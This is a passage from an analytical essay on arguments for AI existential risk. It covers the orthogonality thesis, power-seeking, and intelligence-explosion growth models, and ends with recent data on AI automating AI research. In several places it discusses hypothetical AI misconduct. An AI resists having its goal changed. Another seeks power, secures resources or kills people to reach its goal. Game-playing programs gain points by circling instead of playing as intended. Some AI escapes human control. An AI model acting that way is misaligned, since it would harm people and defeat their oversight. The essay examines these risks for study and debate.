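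Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, written with other members of the AI Futures Project, is more explicit about the growth premise. It identifies the main disagreement as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. The reply contains little of the evidence for this premise and refers readers to the project's separate forecasts.

As it does for forecasting, the reply argues against any ceiling at the human level by pointing to geniuses whom later geniuses surpassed. A reader who agreed with the project's overall case objected in the comments that these examples show only modest gains. Einstein was not exponentially smarter than Newton, and the aircraft carrier Nimitz is not exponentially bigger than the Titanic. The objection is fair, because disproving a ceiling at the human level doesn't show how far above it AI could go, or how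 quickly.

The reply gives less support for the advantage premise. It compares a hostile superintelligence to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, because the precautions that stop ordinary hackers won't stop a determined state. But the Mossad has a state's money and agents as well as clever staff. The comparison works only if the superintelligence has already acquired similar resources, so it illustrates the advantage premise but doesn't support it.

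Alexander and his co-authors add that even if true superintelligence is impossible, people would still face machines as capable as the brightest humans, many times faster and easy to mass-produce. This version of the argument depends less on the disputed word, but it still needs a premise about power, since many fast copies of a brilliant person would need computers to run on and some way to act.

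### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, based on a first draft by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They avoid much of the trouble over "superintelligence" by using "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

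This is a definition by task, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it makes sense. They also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. According to the essay, when AI takes over a task today, the people who did it can usually move to another, and the work that AI can't do limits overall progress. Strong AGI would by definition adapt to new tasks at least as well as top humans, so people would lose their advantage in adapting.

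That is a large concession from writers who call superintelligence incoherent or impossible. They accept that a system defined only by what it can do would have extraordinary effects, and the essay gives the argument for this. But they don't accept the thick sense. A technology can upend the labour market without growing beyond any known limit or being able to defeat everyone who opposes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't think anyone will develop it in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from repeated use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. This makes their distinction between capability and power less clear, since some capabilities would require the same real-world access that gives a system power.

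Some of the essay's forecasts are already out of date. Both camps expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's mathematics results came out in October 2026. The camps' agreement about what strong AGI would mean doesn't depend on those dates.

The remaining dispute is about the bridging premises. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and other bottlenecks to hold it back. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI can't overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design. But Asterisk quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

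In the meantime, both camps want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of data centres or nuclear weapons, and they want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company might keep secret.

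## Whether one notion of intelligence can support both control loss and arbitrary goals

Nobody would need to fear an uncontrollable AI that always wanted what was good for people. The argument that AI threatens human survival therefore needs a premise about the AI's goals as well as one about control. In a 2021 article in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between these premises. Their charge is separate from the one about growth and strategic advantage. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

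1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI puts humanity's survival at risk.

They call step 1 the singularity claim, and step 2 is known as the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

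Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake rather than as a step towards something else, on the other. He called the axes orthogonal, or at right angles, because he thought almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI might care only about making paperclips, or about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

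There are a few exceptions. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that anyone will build a superintelligence that counts grains of sand or, as Bostrom noted, that it would be easy to give a superintelligence the goal we want.

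### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the singularity claim is about general intelligence, by which they mean a greater degree of human intelligence, including the ability to step back from what one is doing and ask whether it is worth doing. They think the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal.

General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't make the argument valid, because a fact about the instrumental part of a mind may not be true of the whole mind. For example, a route planner can find the way to any address, even one at the bottom of a harbour. A taxi driver may be just as good at finding routes and still refuse to drive there.

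The argument is valid only if both steps use the same kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon try each kind and conclude that neither supports both steps.

### If intelligence is general, why keep a bizarre goal?

People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth a lifetime. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. They consider four answers: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect, revise and act.

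The fact that some intelligent beings change their goals doesn't show that all possible ones would. Intelligent humans have had very different goals. Armstrong's examples of brilliant people range from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with home-made bombs. On the other side, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Aaronson may be right that intelligence and decency tend to go together in people, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that exceptions be possible.

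Häggström (2021) gives the most detailed reply, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since it could do any thinking that people can do. He also agrees that it would act on its goals, because an AI's goal just is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but expects it would hardly ever revise its final goal.

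Suppose a paperclip-making AI evaluates whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems. Because it hasn't switched yet, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If it predicts a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal. For the same reason, it would try to stop anyone else from changing its goal. More intelligence would make its predictions more accurate, but it would still judge the goals by the number of paperclips.

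The paperclip maker would switch goals in some unusual situations. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures it and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips forever. Switching produces more paperclips, so it switches. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use cases like this in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) to argue against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. These cases do not refute a weaker version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some suitable environment. The paperclip maker also switches because of a threat, without any moral insight.

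The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must always have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than simply making paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

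Totschnig disputes that assumption in *Fully autonomous AI*, arguing that an AI that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal. But he leaves open whether the new goal would include respect for people. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, whom Blackman interviewed for the podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, go further and argue that general intelligence brings the freedom to reject whatever values its makers provide. If they are right, a general AI might abandon kindness as readily as the goal of making paperclips. Müller and Cannon therefore need to show that reflection leads to safe goals, not only that it can change an AI's goals.

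### If intelligence is instrumental, how does it leave the board?

Suppose instead that both steps are about instrumental intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo already had a great deal of it in one narrow field, but posed no threat because it had no information about the world outside the board. Müller and Cannon discuss an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which a computer with the goal of playing excellent chess realises that it would do better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and might even decide to kill everyone who could interfere. They object that this computer has gone beyond the problem its makers set, and ask why, if it can do that, it can't also consider whether chess matters.

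Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think an AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity.

But all the general's decisions still serve the goal of winning the war. She can take the widest possible view of how to win without asking whether the war is just, as many successful commanders have done. The comparison shows that a dangerous AI would have to choose its own subgoals, but it takes a further argument to show that the AI would also question its final goal.

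AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, is a clearer example. It considers every computable environment but never questions the reward it is trying to maximise, and Müller and Cannon accept that it has no room to revise its rewards. AIXI shows that considering a very wide range of environments doesn't logically require reflecting on goals, though it doesn't show what real machines would do, because nobody can build it.

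They also imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. They list four thoughts that it could supposedly have and ten that it couldn't, and say that the line between them seems arbitrary. The table gives six of the thoughts and adds what each would mean to a machine whose only goal is to win at Go.

| Thought | Supposedly available? | What it means to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| It can't win if someone turns it off. | yes | true and useful |
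| It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. | yes | useful if the plan would work |
| Killing everyone would improve its chances. | yes | useful if true |
| Stabbing its opponent would hurt her, so it should avoid doing so. | no | the injury is a fact, but avoiding it matters only if it affects the game |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it. | no | true when a good reputation helps it win |
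| Some things are more important than its winning at Go. | no | false by its own standard |

Häggström points out that "available" is ambiguous. If it means that the machine can consider a thought, then all fourteen thoughts are available, because people can consider them. If it means that the machine would come to believe the thought, greater intelligence can make some thoughts less available, since an intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the machine will reject some of the moral claims because they are false. If "better" means "causing less suffering", it may accept them and not care.

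One reader made the same point in an online discussion with Müller and Cannon. In the reader's example, you are trapped in a lifelike simulation where the other people are only puppets, and all real human beings, including your children, will suffer forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would gladly bribe the puppet playing Black and have no patience with anyone who called it dishonourable, though you would still understand honour perfectly well. The example shows that ruthless thoughts about Go are compatible with full human intelligence. It doesn't show that anyone could care about Go for its own sake, because you would be acting out of love for real people.

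Cannon's later paper *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* describes the distinction as one between solving a problem and defining what the problem is. An AI that could only solve problems might deal with climate change by getting rid of people. Cannon suggests making AI more like us, with a body and a place in the world, so that the same things seem relevant to it as to us. Cannon therefore treats a powerful but purely instrumental AI as a real danger. The 2021 article had also conceded that such an AI could do great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage, but denied that superintelligence would be the cause.

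### Knowing what is right without caring

These replies assume that a machine could know that something is wrong and still not be moved. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, no moral discovery could by itself stop the Go machine. Bostrom claims that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

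- Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but some stronger desire could override them.
- An agent could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine might be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires.

The first reason is the most convincing, since people often do what they believe is wrong because they want something else more. The second fits badly with Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence. If a system greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains and there are moral truths that people can discover, we would expect the system to discover them too.

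According to Häggström, intelligence guarantees morality only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them acts on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, though he doesn't rule it out.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung cites a survey in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. In the same survey, 41% favoured internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings a motive or a reason to act on it. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks those who believe in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

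Even internalism would not make a superintelligence safe, according to Dung. Consider a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and feels no urge to behave well. Internalists don't usually deny that there could be such a person. They say that she isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong, perhaps because she uses the word without fully meaning it. By the same reasoning, a machine could explain why killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and an internalist would conclude only that it had never made a genuine moral judgement. This seems to me<br>

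a strong reply, because the danger depends on what the machine does and not on how philosophers classify its judgements.

A perfectly moral machine would not necessarily spare us either. Häggström recalls a suggestion from Bostrom's 2014 book that if pleasure were the only thing of objective value, a moral superintelligence would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

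### What a definition by task changes

In the online discussion, a reader told Müller and Cannon that most people who worry about AI think it could escape control, not that it certainly would. They accepted that this might change the argument's form, and restated it with a single condition: if a superintelligent system might realistically be both out of control and able to have any goal, humanity is at risk. This version doesn't equivocate, because "superintelligent" appears only once. The remaining dispute is whether one system could have both properties.

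A definition by task gives a similar result. Suppose that "superintelligent" means outperforming the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning across many fields. The argument becomes:

1. Companies may build a system with this level of performance, and people may be unable to control it.
2. A system with this level of performance could have almost any final goal.
3. Therefore companies may build an uncontrollable system whose goals are disastrous for people.

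The word "intelligence" now has the same meaning throughout the argument. Planning across fields covers the general's wide view, and the definition doesn't specify whether the system also questions its goals. The claim about losing control still needs its own support.

However, Müller and Cannon can ask whether ethical reflection is one of the tasks. Häggström agrees that ethics is clearly a domain of interest, so a good list of tasks should include it. Testers might ask a system to find the flaw in a moral argument or advise a hospital on who should get a scarce drug. They would grade its answers, and a system that didn't care about ethics could still give excellent ones. If the testers reward whatever most experts find convincing, the system only needs to predict what will convince those experts. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which defines wisdom partly as asking whether a goal deserves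 pursuit, notes that intelligence has benchmarks while the evidence for wisdom comes from individual cases.

Testers could instead add a task such as "gives up a goal when there is good moral reason to". Suppose that Ledger, the imaginary system from earlier, now beats the best people at 999 of its 1,000 tasks and fails only this one. Good's definition would exclude it and Bostrom's would probably include it, but Ledger would be equally dangerous either way. If the definition required success at this task, every superintelligence would be willing to abandon bad goals, but only because a machine that refused would not count as one.

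Critics of the orthogonality thesis would do better to argue that no system could master the other 999 tasks without caring about ethics. Dung discusses a similar suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems that become superintelligent would tend to become moral too, though exceptions might be possible.

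*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects a sharp separation between intelligence and values, arguing that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but companies don't have to produce AI by natural selection, and an intelligence organised around its own survival wouldn't necessarily care about human survival.

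Dung finds some evidence for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. Developers can train capable systems on very different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce a system that can handle many complex real-world tasks.

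Armstrong, who defines superhuman AI by tasks, has an argument that doesn't depend on training. Suppose someone builds an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. Someone else connects it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI lists some possible actions, asks the Oracle how many paperclips each would produce, and picks the best. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maker, although the Oracle doesn't have that goal. Denying that such a combination is possible means denying that anyone could build an obedient Oracle. A critic might accept that implication and say that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle would always refuse to help with a massacre, but this is a strong claim about every possible design, and it needs more support than the fact that people sometimes change their minds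 about their goals.

The orthogonality thesis therefore seems likely to be true as a claim about what is possible, but the argument for danger also needs a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have. Developers will choose training methods with particular goals in mind, and they may succeed in instilling them. Many writers argue that AI systems with very different final goals would all seek power as a means to them, which would make a wide range of goals dangerous. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits Gallow and Thorstad with showing that nobody had yet given a satisfactory formal argument that AI systems would generally seek power in this way. Dung concludes that the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely and if harmless goals are very difficult to instil, and he calls both strong assumptions.

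## Whether superhuman AI research restores unbounded growth

A machine with bad goals is far more dangerous if it keeps improving. A superintelligence in the thin sense needn't improve at all, so anyone who expects growth has to supply a bridging premise. Good offered one in 1965. Written out in steps, his argument is:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. A superintelligence is better than people at intellectual tasks, including designing AI.
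3. It can therefore design a better AI than people can. Since people designed it, that means an AI better than itself.
4. The new AI can design a better one in turn, and so on without end.

Good went straight from step 2 to the explosion, and Chalmers later spelled out the reasoning in step 3. A task-based definition supports step 2 only if the system that meets it is superhuman at AI research. Ledger, the imaginary system that beats the best people at 950 tasks out of 1,000, couldn't start the explosion if AI research were among the other 50. A program that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre at everything else might start the explosion without being a superintelligence.

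Step 4 requires only that each AI design a better one, which doesn't guarantee unbounded growth. If each AI is 10% better than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the latest is more than 100 times as good as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no AI is ever more than about 21% better than the original, even though each still designs a better one. To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious reason to doubt it.

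### An explosion without intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence can't grow exponentially if nobody can put it on a scale. Chalmers had anticipated this in 2010 with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two abilities, *G* and *H*, and makes three assumptions:

- People can create systems with more of *G* than people have.
- Among the systems that follow, more *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*.
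- A large enough increase in *G* brings an increase in *H*, an ability that we care about for its own sake.

*G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. If the assumptions hold, both will explode unless something keeps the systems or their owners from using these abilities. The assumptions need to hold only for as many generations as it takes the systems to far surpass people in these abilities.

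This answers the objection about a single scale, since programming ability is much easier to compare between systems than intelligence is. But the choice of measure still matters. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will probably fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first, so the measure has to match what we ordinarily mean by the ability.

Chalmers thought the likeliest obstacle was a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or might forbid them. The systems might also decline to build successors because doing so wasn't in their interests. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop designing successors if it can't be sure they will share that goal.

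### A model of the growth

Economists have a standard way to describe research that builds on earlier research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers have adapted a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones to AI:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the software, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
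- λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, *L* depends on *A*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the formula, with the number of computers fixed, gives

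growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β).

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, software that becomes 16 times as efficient gives the company 16 times as many AI researchers, which would make progress four times as fast if ideas were no harder to find. But ideas do get harder to find, which halves that speed, so the growth rate doubles. If instead λ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the extra researchers only double the speed of progress, the difficulty of finding ideas divides it by four, and the growth rate halves.

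With λ − β = 0.25, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.84 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a total of about 6.3 times as long as the first. With λ − β = −0.25, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ − β = 0.25 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.25 |
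|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 6.1 years | 20 years | 164 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 6.3 years | infinite | infinite |

In the right-hand column, the software still passes any given level eventually, but it takes generations. In this model, the sign of λ − β determines whether growth is explosive, not whether it ever stops. With the growth in the right-hand column, people would have more time to study each doubling than the one before, whereas in the left-hand column most of the growth would come in the last year.

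### What stops the curve

The left-hand column predicts infinitely good software at 6.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He compares the model to physics models that give sensible answers up to some point and then break down because a force they omit becomes dominant.

Ord pays particular attention to what he calls the generation time, which is how long one AI takes to produce the next. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test each model. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. A company that needs at least a month per generation can complete only a finite number of generations in six years, however large each improvement is.

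This rules out reaching infinity, but it isn't very reassuring. Suppose that each doubling in the left-hand column needs a new training run of at least three months. The ninth doubling, completed after about five years, is the first to take that minimum time, and doublings then continue at four a year. The software becomes a million times as efficient after 7.7 years instead of 6.1.

The height of the ceiling matters more. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the best that any neural network could do, and a lack of training data on subjects people rarely write about. He warns that growth might stall well below the limits of intelligence. Some parts of the work have obvious ceilings. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient.

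On the path Ord finds plausible, AI first grows at the speed set by human researchers. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but steady rate when the generation time can't fall any further, and finally levels off. This path is enough for the argument for danger, because if growth levels off a thousandfold above today's best researchers, people will be no better placed than if it had never levelled off. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human brains close to the highest possible level of intelligence. That is a good reason to expect some room above us, but we can't infer from it how much of that room AI researchers could reach with the chips and data they have.

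### Thorstad and Chollet

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion need far more evidence than they have given. He argues, among other things, that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, computers have become exponentially faster while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

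Ord answers the chess example by pointing out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by odds, and neither description is more correct. A straight line on a chart of ratings therefore isn't evidence of diminishing returns, nor is a steep curve on some other chart evidence of an explosion.

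The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious problem, but the model already includes it as β, and what matters is whether λ is larger. The number of researchers needed to keep computer chips improving has risen about 18-fold since the 1970s, but chips improved about a millionfold over 40 years of doubling every two years. A constant growth rate over that period implies that λ was nearly five times β. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as chip performance, progress would have accelerated sharply. Many other industries have had much poorer returns, so the chip figures don't settle what would happen with AI, but they do show that growth could explode if the researchers were software, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

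In a 2017 essay, Chollet objects that a brain can't make itself more intelligent in isolation, because most of what makes people capable comes from their civilisation, including its language and laboratories. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, and a very high IQ seldom leads to great discoveries. He also points out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and then to more discoveries. Yet scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

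The point about isolated minds works against an older picture of the explosion, in which one program rewrites itself alone. It has little force against an AI company, which gives its systems the whole scientific literature, a data centre and thousands of colleagues. The comparison with science is stronger, although "linear" again depends on how we measure discoveries. But the model is explosive because progress produces more researchers, a step that science has lacked. Better AI software produces more AI researchers the same day, whereas biologists still take about 25 years to raise and train, however good their microscopes are.

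Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, quantify this difference. They calculate that if AI took over all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The paper also cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns to research effort, the ratio of λ to β. Based on past progress in three subfields of AI, their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9. Any ratio above 1 gives accelerating growth. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation.

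These estimates are very uncertain. They also come from years when AI companies were continually buying more chips, so they don't directly measure what extra researchers would achieve without more chips.

### Can researchers replace chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on the final training of its models and the other 90% on experiments. If a company gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

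How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company gets 1,000 times as much research labour and no extra compute, and that labour starts out as a third of its research effort. (Researchers' pay has been about a third of the cost of training a model.) Under the formula economists usually use,

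research output = (⅓ × 1,000^ρ + ⅔)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 (labour easily replaces compute) | 126 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0 (every idea needs a fixed amount of compute) | none |

The feedback loop could be very strong if σ is 2, but would hardly exist if σ is 0.5. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how the relative prices of researchers and compute affected how much of each AI companies used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive.

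Much depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software improvements alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, which suggests that experiments must grow this way. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AIs doing research might get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they could do with twice the people or twice the chips.

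Researchers may also need more compute to benefit from a new idea once they have found it. Many past improvements in AI software have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. But they add that companies may have found ideas of this kind because they were building ever-larger models, and that researchers who knew they had a fixed number of chips would look for different ideas.

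Parts of the research that AI can't speed up cause a similar problem. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls from $100 million to $50.05 million, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other process. As in Amdahl's law, the unimproved part limits the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and an observer in the middle of one could easily mistake it for an explosion.

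### Bottlenecks outside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is broader because it covers every external bottleneck to building and deploying powerful AI. Their original essay contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand the driving only slowly.

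The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learned so little from each mile, and better software could learn more. This is a good reply to the claim that design can't help with external bottlenecks, because a system that learns more from less data depends less on the outside world. But better learning doesn't eliminate those bottlenecks, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however well the researchers learn from it.

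Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also covers both slow deployment and bottlenecks in development, and only the bottlenecks would stop the growth. Slow deployment would delay AI's effects on hospitals and farms, but a company could still use one model to build the next without selling either. AI research is mostly digital, and a researcher can often tell within hours whether a change has made a model better, so it depends less on the outside world than driving or medicine does. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the most capable systems will have to learn from real use. If they are right, AI research will become more like developing self-driving cars as it advances.

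Another of their arguments concerns the research community. AI researchers have often crowded around fashionable ideas, for example by neglecting neural networks for decades, and a study of 241 academic subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in those that publish more papers. In the model, this would mean a low λ. A million copies of one AI, all with the same taste in ideas, might lower it further. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen.

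### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI is quickly taking over research work at AI companies, according to the companies' own records. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026.

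AI has also improved at choosing the next step in a project. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation organisation METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. People tend to overestimate such gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

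Cunningham and colleagues then ask how large the gain would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making AI software ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to a model's score. They also estimate that the ratio of λ to β is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With that ratio, the loop sustains itself only if 15 more points make research about ten times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

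Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. If it only makes them twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point.

This is the best available test of whether an explosion has started, but it is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the ratio of λ to β and lower the threshold to about 7% per point. A fourfold gain would then be enough, though a twofold gain still wouldn't. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness to researchers rose quickly, so the most recent models probably contributed more per point than the early ones. Cunningham and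 colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but they don't rule out that it will in the near future.

The calculation leaves out money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which in turn produce more capable AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build, but it could make up for weakness in the software loop. It is also easier to interrupt. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

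### When it might happen

Forecasters have been moving their dates earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its median dates for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

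Their dates for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines only slightly in its next update, but better modelling and evidence made the group somewhat more confident in them.

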